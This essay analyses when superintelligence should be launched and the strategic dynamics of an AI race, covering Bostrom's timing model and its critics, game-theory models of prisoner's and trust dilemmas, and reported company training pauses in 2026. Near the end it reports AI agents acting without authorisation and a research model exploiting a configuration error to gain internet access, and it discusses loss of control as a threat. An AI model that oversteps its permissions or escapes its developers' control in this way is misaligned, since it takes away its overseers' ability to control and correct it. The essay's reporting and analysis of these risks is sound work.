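Many moral and political theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. Bostrom argues that doing so favours an earlier launch, since the worst-off include many old and sick people who cannot wait. But this depends on who counts as badly off. If a person has had a full life by about 70, the young have more to lose from an early catastrophe, and the best launch date is later. Bostrom rejects that view because old age might not bring illness and loneliness after a successful launch. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80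 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value even a short time in poor health, but it didn't test whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

### Wealth compared with longer life

Longer life matters more to this argument than wealth does. Jones studied the trade-off between growth and extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), before he estimated how much to spend on AI safety. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

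A one-off gamble shows why. Suppose AI either makes everyone richer for the rest of their lives or kills them. Suppose too that a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, roughly what Jones's later figures imply for a person with 40 years left. The highest risk worth taking is then g / (4.5 + g), where g is the yearly gain in well-being from being richer, measured in years of consumption at its present level and value.

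| Value of an extra dollar to someone ten times richer | Highest risk worth taking to become 10 times richer | To become 1,000 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 34% | 61% |
| One hundredth as much | 17% | 18% |
| One thousandth as much | 10% | 10% |

If extra money loses its value quickly, even unimaginable wealth doesn't justify much more risk than ordinary prosperity. Extra years of life need not lose value this way, so doubling everyone's remaining years at the same standard of living would justify a risk of up to 50% in this model, whichever row of the table is right. This is why Jones finds that people should tolerate much more total risk if AI also lowers mortality. The case for rapid development is considerably weaker than Bostrom's if it promises only economic growth.

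### The claim that delay harms the living

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written in favour of faster AI development, thinks the effect on people now alive should decide how fast AI is developed. One of his critics argued that any reduction in the risk of catastrophe outweighs a few years of delay because so much of the future is at stake. Barnett replied that there is no good evidence about what values future AI systems will have. Their values might be better than ours, in which case delay would risk making our mistakes permanent. He thinks a tiny imbalance in the evidence, such as a 51% chance that delay helps, is too fragile a basis for policy. He concludes that people should rely on effects they can estimate with some confidence, and he believes faster development is likely to be better for people now alive.

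If the evidence about delay were balanced, we would not expect delay to lower the risk, and people would die during the wait without any gain in safety. But an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive today, so caring only about them doesn't settle the question in favour of speed. At present death rates, a year's delay benefits them if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Barnett needs to show that another year of safety research would lower the risk by less than that. Uncertainty about the values of distant AI systems isn't enough, because researchers might still learn how to prevent more immediate failures.

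### People who do not exist yet

Leaving out future people changes the answer. In the earlier example, waiting twenty years instead of three reduces the risk of extinction from 11% to 0.4%, but it also reduces a living person's chance of reaching the good future from 83% to 60%. That is why the earlier date is better in Bostrom's model. Someone who gives future generations the weight Bostrom gave them in 2003 would wait the twenty years.

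Someone who counts future people can still want superintelligence fairly soon, because other disasters might destroy humanity during the wait. The same rule applies, with the yearly risk of those disasters in place of ordinary mortality. If that risk were 0.1% a year, the best wait in the example would be about 18 years and the risk at launch about 0.5%. Binder (2021) used a similar model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole. He therefore thinks that sharing safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, since it could encourage such people to launch sooner.

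Even a little concern for future generations makes a large difference. One of Bostrom's readers reran his model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the example above, they would wait about 11 years instead of three, and the risk at launch would fall from 11% to about 2%.

Another reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, because average life expectancy is the same in both cases. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet anyone who cares about the future should prefer that plan to a 97% chance of extinction, because some people would survive to have descendants.

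Bostrom answered that 97% is only the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and that he never meant it as a verdict on acceptable risk. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That may well be true, but the model leaves out this moral consideration, and others that it leaves out could count against the gamble.

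In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom can disown the conclusions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later, and he dreads what policymakers might do with it. In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethics, and that philosophers can reasonably study one part at a time. He also says in the paper that he isn't endorsing any particular policy, although its practical advice is easier to remember than that disclaimer.

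### What living people want

Existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want their children to survive them, and some want the world to go on. Häggström suspects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would refuse even 1% and find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to assume they have misunderstood their own interests.

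Bostrom notes that grandparents may want to delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want it sooner for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. They might cancel out if people only wanted their relatives to live longer, but many parents also want their children to outlive them, as children normally do, and that cannot happen if everyone dies together. Bostrom accepts that people may want the world not to end, but says this wish belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he postponed.

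Bostrom's readers disagreed about how strong the wish is. One argued that most people care mainly about their families and friends, pointing to falling birth rates and the weak response to climate change. Others replied that governments plan for nuclear waste to remain safe for centuries. They added that caring less about future people than about present ones is very different from not minding if there are none. This distinction weakens Bostrom's case, because even a modest concern for the future can more than triple the best wait, as in the 10% example.

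Another reader observed that, by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality. If one had done so and lost, nobody alive today would have been born. A defender could answer that earlier generations had no realistic prospect of immortality, so the same reasoning would not have justified their gamble. But then the case for gambling today depends on how likely immortality is now.

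### Consent

Häggström argues that anyone planning to launch superintelligence needs the informed consent of the people they would put at risk, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone on Earth, including healthy people who would never have agreed to it. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

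Bostrom replied in the discussion that studying the risks of surgery is useful even though the patient has the right to decide. His calculations could inform the decision about AI whoever makes it, and he expects the process not to be fully legitimate in any case. This is a fair defence of the research, but it means the paper does not establish that a company or a government may take the gamble, even if the gamble would benefit the average person.

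The objection is also a problem for advocates of a halt, because a dying patient who wants to take the risk has not consented to a ban, and a majority that voted for one would be deciding for that patient too. Häggström's rule applies only to launching, which could kill everyone. That limit seems reasonable. People on both sides impose risks on others, but a halt leaves most people with the lives they already expected and lets them change their minds later.

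Averages can hide this problem. Suppose that only one person in ten receives the new medicine and everyone else who survives has the usual 40 years left. Survivors would have 176 years left on average, so launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and gain no extra years.

### The assumed cure

Bostrom assumes in his tables that a successful superintelligence would extend life enormously. Doubting this weakens the case less than one might expect. If a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, the average is again 176 years and the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is again 77%. With a 1% chance, the average drops to about 54 years and the acceptable risk to 25%. Someone who cares only about average lifespan could therefore think such life extension very unlikely and still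 accept a considerable risk. The same arithmetic could justify risking everyone's life for an unlikely benefit, which is a reason to distrust a standard based only on the average.

The model also includes no outcome worse than immediate death. Some readers feared worse outcomes, such as a small group using obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. If that future were as bad as the good future is good, each percentage point of its probability would count against launching about twice as much as a percentage point of extinction risk.

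There might also be other ways to extend life. If medicine had a 50% chance of giving people now alive 1,400 years without superintelligence, their average life expectancy would be 720 years, and the cut-off risk for launching now rather than never would fall from 97% to 49%. Several readers complained that Bostrom modelled the speed of safety research in detail but never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is. He did consider how one would affect the best time to launch. If people became confident, for example, that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them could still expect to be alive when it came.

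## The Moloch problem: when competition makes every competitor worse off

People who make the argument from competition often picture AI development as a trap in which all developers hurry, although each might prefer to go slowly. The blogger Scott Alexander gave such traps a popular name in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". The name comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient demon, stands for a civilisation that consumes its own people. Alexander wanted to explain why some outcomes persist even though everyone involved would prefer something else.

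One of his examples is a garment maker in a cutthroat industry. The owner would like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper competitors would put him out of business. The competitors may be just as kind as he is. If they all raised wages together, none of them would lose ground to the others, but nobody can count on the rest to do it. In general, competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others copy them or fail. In the end nobody has an edge, and they have all lost something they valued. For AI developers, the thing lost would be the time they spend on safety.

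Alexander names several things that keep such races from reaching the bottom. Competitors may have enough spare resources to behave somewhat decently and still survive. Physical limits can make ruthlessness unprofitable, since workers deprived of sleep get little done. Competition also often rewards people for giving others what they want. A coffee grower can't let quality fall too far, because customers would leave. But the grower would gain from a pesticide that raised the harvest and slowly poisoned customers without their knowledge. AI companies are in a similar position, because their customers can tell whether a product is useful but not whether its successors will be controllable.

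The last brake is coordination, which for Alexander means an agreement and some way of enforcing it. A government can require every garment maker to pay a minimum wage, so that no owner who pays it loses business to a rival who pays less. Alexander expects technology to weaken the other three brakes, so he relies most on this one. But he also notes that officials compete for votes and donations, and that an authority strong enough to end all competition could become a tyranny. No government has authority over the United States and China as each of them has over its own garment makers.

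Two replies dispute how common these traps are. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and suggests that niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to the idea that coordination always means resisting temptation. Almost nobody eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it, because it is in nobody's interest. If the builders of an uncontrollable superintelligence expected it to destroy them too, they would have as little reason to build it.

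Grace also points to technologies that seem valuable but that countries barely pursue. Her best example is human genetic manipulation, which she thinks would make a country more competitive, yet countries avoid it without any explicit agreement. The comparison is imperfect because genetic manipulation would take decades to give a country an advantage, while a lead in AI might give one within months. She grants that decision-makers could be wrong about the danger of AI, or could expect to enjoy the benefits before the harms arrive.

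### Two kinds of dilemma

Game theorists distinguish two situations that Alexander's essay treats as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, but both would serve less time if neither talked than if both did. The garment makers are in this position because even if they all agreed to raise wages, each would be tempted to cut them again.

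In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side does best to show restraint if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Neither wants to leave to catch a hare as long as he believes the other will stay.

Alexander also gives the example of an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or fails to enforce the rule. People obey only because everyone else does. If they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again.

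An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The only stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual defection, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

The argument from competition usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues trace the reasoning to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and describe critics of a halt as believing that racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. If that is right, a state would cheat even on a rival it knew to be honest, and only penalties could make it keep an agreement. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, a state would not want to cheat on an honest rival. An agreement could still fail because the states suspect each other, but inspections and experience can reduce that suspicion.

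### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers shows how the two dilemmas differ. Two equally capable states can each race or pause. A state that pauses takes as long as safety requires, so one of the two still builds superintelligence eventually. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to the rival is worth 0. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which has a payoff of −C for each state. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a state that races alone wins 90% of the time.

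If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. If both race, they have an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe and share the wins equally, so each expects 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15C. The table gives one state's payoff for each pair of choices.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff to this state | If C = 1 | If C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.615 | 0.315 |
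| Races | Races | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.085 − 0.15C | −0.065 | −0.365 |

If the rival races, racing is better by 0.34 whatever the value of C. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when 0.765 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, that is, when C is below about 1.77. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a trust dilemma above it.

C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing to the rival, in units of the difference between winning and losing. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a C of zero and faces a prisoner's dilemma. To reach the line, a leader has to think the gap between a safe win and catastrophe is about 2.8 times the gap between a safe win and defeat. Many people would probably put the ratio much higher, since a defeated country's citizens can still be alive.

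The line between the two dilemmas also depends on r, the risk of catastrophe from racing, and falls at C = 0.4/r − 0.9. That is 3.1 for a 10% risk, 7.1 for a 5% risk and 39 for a 1% risk. A leader who thinks catastrophe very improbable is therefore much more likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, even if he regards extinction as far worse than defeat.

A high C doesn't guarantee a halt, because each state still needs enough confidence that the other will pause. Pausing is the better choice only if the rival's chance of pausing is at least 0.34 / (0.15C + 0.075). This threshold falls as a state's fear of catastrophe grows, from 91% if C is 2 to 65% if C is 3 and 22% if C is 10.

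Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains nothing by cheating if its rival is likely enough to notice and join the race before losing anything. The chance of being noticed in time must be 34% to remove the gain from cheating when C is 1, and 78% when C is 0. Both states would then have the payoffs of a trust dilemma, so states may be able to change a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

Nintil's suggestion has less effect in this game. If each state gives its rival's gains and losses 5% of the weight it gives its own, the line between the dilemmas falls only from 1.77 to 1.55. A little goodwill matters when the two sides are already close to that line, but if C is 1, each state would have to give its rival's interests about 20% of the weight of its own before it stopped wanting to cheat.

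### Why more rivals and more information can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and none considers stopping. Each team also has a capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

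A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Lower enmity has the same effect as a higher C in the worked game, where the line at 1.77 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.36.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

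s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, or zero if μ is at least e × n. The risk grows with the number of teams because each team has less chance of winning by being careful when it has more rivals, so it gives up less by cutting corners.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. Armstrong and colleagues find that its level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity (e). With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake it. The table applies their formulas to the case where e is 1 and μ is 2.

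| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same moderate level of safety, while those that know they are nearly tied also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Less enmity greatly reduces the risk, which falls from 60% to 20% for five uninformed teams when enmity (e) drops from 1 to 0.5.

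Neither pattern always holds. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams can be safer if they all know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to skimp on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge and building trust between those that remain. Their result about information counts against the hope that openness alone will calm a race, since companies can see from public rankings of AI models how close their rivals are. But the result covers only knowledge of a rival's capabilities, not knowledge of whether it has kept a promise to pause, because the teams in the model never make such promises.

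### Whether a race for military supremacy is a trust dilemma

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI as capable as humans across the board. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to build such AI are also reasons not to. They grant two assumptions that supporters of a race make: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act above all to survive.

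If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished building it. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The system's power would have to grow very fast to be decisive, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

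Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would do worse by winning such a race than by joining in mutual restraint, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least one-in-nine likely to do the same. They infer that even far from perfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

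The conclusion depends heavily on how much worse racing alone is than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state that fears losing control of AI would still race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about national survival will prefer the 10% risk, even though that risk threatens all of humanity.

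In the worked game, this government has a C of zero, so the other dangers would have to make racing unattractive. A lone racer in that game expects 0.765, against 0.5 from a mutual pause, so war or a coup would have to ruin more than about 35% of lone races before a state preferred the pause. Katzke and Futerman think that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough. For a state that dreads defeat this much, the probability would have to be considerably higher.

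Their argument also applies only to states that race for military power. A company seeking revenue, or a government seeking economic growth, may want to move fast without expecting to dominate anyone.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues offer a more general model, in a May 2026 preprint that had not been through peer review. It also has two states that can race or pause, but the states need not be equal. Four variables describe the situation:

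- the capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the value of a safe win as its unit;
- technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can upset the better-placed state.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ behaves more like luck. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

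A state that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Its gain in speed over a state that pauses is B = (1 − s)/σ. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W × (1 − exp(−B)) × q / (1 − s) − 1

It prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ s × W × (exp(B) − 1) × q / (1 − s) − 1

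For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, q is 0.5, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The lower threshold is close to the line at 1.77 in the worked game.

The frontrunner and the laggard each have their own pair of thresholds. Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to divide the possibilities into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The table shows the range of C for each world at three sizes of lead, with W still at 1 and σ at 0.1.

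| World and stable outcome | Equal states | Frontrunner has a 73% chance | Frontrunner has an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust: both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Subversion: only the laggard races | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

The worked game has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, because a state that pauses alone in that game does not reduce the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that only the winner's precautions matter. An equal state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, its system is safe. Pausing therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and a state that fears catastrophe enough will accept probable defeat for that reduction. Whether real countries would do so depends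 on whether one country's caution makes the world safer while others race.

Subversion appears when the frontrunner is far ahead. Its lead is large enough for it to pause, but the laggard races because the pause is its only chance to win. A smaller lead also causes trouble. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a laggard with a 27% chance of winning can raise it to 62% by racing against a frontrunner that pauses, while an equal state can raise its chance from 50% to 82%. The laggard gains slightly more and is less likely to end up launching a dangerous system of its own, so keeping it in a joint halt takes a C of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for an equal. These results contradict the paper's statement that the temptation to race peaks when the states are neck and neck. A treaty that offered the laggard a share of the benefits would reduce the temptation by lowering W.

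More luck also makes a halt easier, because cutting corners is then less certain to bring victory. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7 and σ stays at 0.1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

Other researchers have arrived at different dilemmas because they included different factors. Roussel and colleagues cite Robin Young, who also treated the race as a trust dilemma in 2025, and a 2026 RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon that combines both dilemmas. The RAND model includes the returns that states earn along the way and their beliefs about the costs and about when advanced AI will arrive.

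### What leaders believe about the payoffs

These models give conditions under which a halt would be stable, but we can't use any of them to estimate how likely those conditions are to hold. Nobody has measured C for the United States or China, and each government will act on what its leaders believe C to be.

Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost, C, is rising. They cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence about C, because people can fear AI whether they think extinction would be three times or a thousand times as bad as a Chinese victory. A government can also test AI systems for safety and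 keep racing. Trump, who denies the danger, would presumably see little reason to pause at any value of C.

The 15% risk is uncertain too. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Those percentages are shares of researchers, so they don't imply a 15% risk. If the risk is 5% instead, the lower threshold for equal states in their model rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The increase is smaller than in the worked game because their racing state gains less speed when it takes less risk.

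Leaders may also differ in how worried they are. Suppose that in the worked game one state has a C of 1 and the other a C of 5. The less worried state will race whatever the other does. The more worried state would pause if the other did, but since the other won't, it races too. A joint halt is stable only if both leaders are above the threshold, so whether one holds depends on the less worried leader.

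Neither side can see the other's C directly, and each may suspect that a rival who warns of extinction is trying to slow it down. Shared evidence of danger could help as much as better treaty terms, provided both sides believe it. It could do harm if it convinced only one side and the other saw a chance to get ahead.

### Many players and many moves

Each state contains several players with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party also competes to keep power in an election every four years, and may favour a policy that brings benefits before the vote even if it would leave the country worse off later. Each government also has to deal with companies, whose interests differ from its own.

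A company receives most of the profit from a successful system but bears only part of the harm from a disaster. If society's C is 10 and the company expects to bear a tenth of the harm, it acts as though C were 1. Companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma with one another while their governments are in a trust dilemma. Extinction is a partial exception, since the company's managers would die with everyone else. A government can solve this problem among companies in its own country the same way it does for the garment makers, with a rule that binds all of them at once, but it can't bind companies abroad.

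More countries may also become able to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect this to leave less room for a stable halt, in line with what Armstrong and colleagues found about extra teams. One suspicious member can cause a pact to fail, and a pact among six states has many more suspicions to overcome than a pact between two.

Real races also involve many moves, while the models reduce them to a single choice. One objection to Alexander's essay was that competitors meet repeatedly. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish cheating in the next round, and trade agreements rely on this threat. For AI, the threat works only if the other side can respond before the cheater has won. That would be possible in a long race of small advances, but not after a sudden leap to superintelligence.

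### Whether winning is worth so much

In most of these models, the winner gets a large prize. Roussel and colleagues name Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum as important critics of the assumption that winning would bring a decisive advantage. Their later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI improves gradually, rivals can roughly keep up by running their own projects.

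A smaller prize makes a joint halt easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.5 in the model of the four worlds, the lower threshold for equal states drops from 1.6 to 0.3. Equal states would then be willing to pause together even if they thought a catastrophe was only moderately worse than defeat.

But states act on what they believe the prize is. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that wrongly fears losing its deterrent could still be quick to strike in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and each may believe it would win a war.

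Doubts about a decisive advantage also weaken part of the case for a trust dilemma. If a lead in AI can't disable nuclear weapons, a rival has much less reason to bomb data centres, so the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe is a weaker reason for restraint. The danger of losing control remains, because a system could escape its makers' control without first giving them command of the world. And if a country would lose little by coming second, it would also lose little by halting alone, which makes the warning that whoever stops will be overtaken much weaker.

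## What happens to a company or country that slows down alone

The argument from competition assumes that whoever halts alone loses ground to rivals. This is nearly always true in the weakest sense, since anyone who stops while others continue ends up behind where they would have been. Opponents of a halt usually make the stronger claim that rivals will overtake whoever stops. Whether this happens depends on how long the halt lasts compared with the lead, and on whether rivals can keep up their speed without a leader to follow. A company nine weeks ahead of its nearest rival can stop for six weeks and still be three weeks ahead.

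No leading company halted all its work in 2026, and neither the American nor the Chinese government slowed its AI industry. Two companies stopped some of their training for days or weeks, so there is a little evidence about how slowing down affects a company, but there are only estimates for countries.

### The company pauses of 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. In June it did not call for a pause, but said it would help build the systems a credible pause would need. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had published a report that left the rules to "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone".

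OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training that summer anyway, after their AI agents had acted without authorisation. OpenAI, the first to disclose a pause, had suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving its model Claude Mythos 5.

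In early September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might adjust its pace, possibly together with other laboratories, although some of them might refuse. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) noted that he had publicly rejected a joint pause in 2023. Days later Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restates its plan, which has three steps:

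1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety, while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The White House and several AI companies later signed an accord that supports similar steps. A company cannot take the second or third step alone. Elon Musk, who runs a rival laboratory, said Amodei was right, and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed.

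Altman then set out his own position, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wrote that pacing has real costs, but that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also saw no need to wait for a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. He thought coordination with other countries was the one area where OpenAI would clearly need the government.

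OpenAI stopped again that month, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its defences and then set teams of AI agents to attack them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the pause covered internal use of the models as well as their training. OpenAI also shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

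The longest planned delay came last, on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how closely they follow their developers' intentions. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with this work by January.

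| Company | When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | From November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

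All four pauses were partial. Anthropic continued small-scale research during the last one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that both companies also kept releasing frontier models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the month it postponed pretraining their successor.

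### Whether rivals gained

Altman says OpenAI's slowdown put it at a real competitive disadvantage. He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in saying so, because he uses this disadvantage to argue for standards that would bind his competitors too. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains the argument that common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground.

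ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion. The rise is weak evidence about how slowing down affects a company, because the shares had traded for less than two weeks and Amodei's essay also contained business news. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and the shares of several software companies fell the same day.

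METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that before the company slowed down, it was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks out of 52 would still advance as far in a year as it used to in 92 weeks. But rivals may have sped up too, and a company's position in the race depends on its speed relative to theirs. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

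Some readers doubted that the delay would slow Anthropic by even six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. The November releases fit that suspicion but don't confirm it. Another reader replied that a fake pause would be risky after such a public announcement, because an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic's staff transfers are harder to dismiss. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

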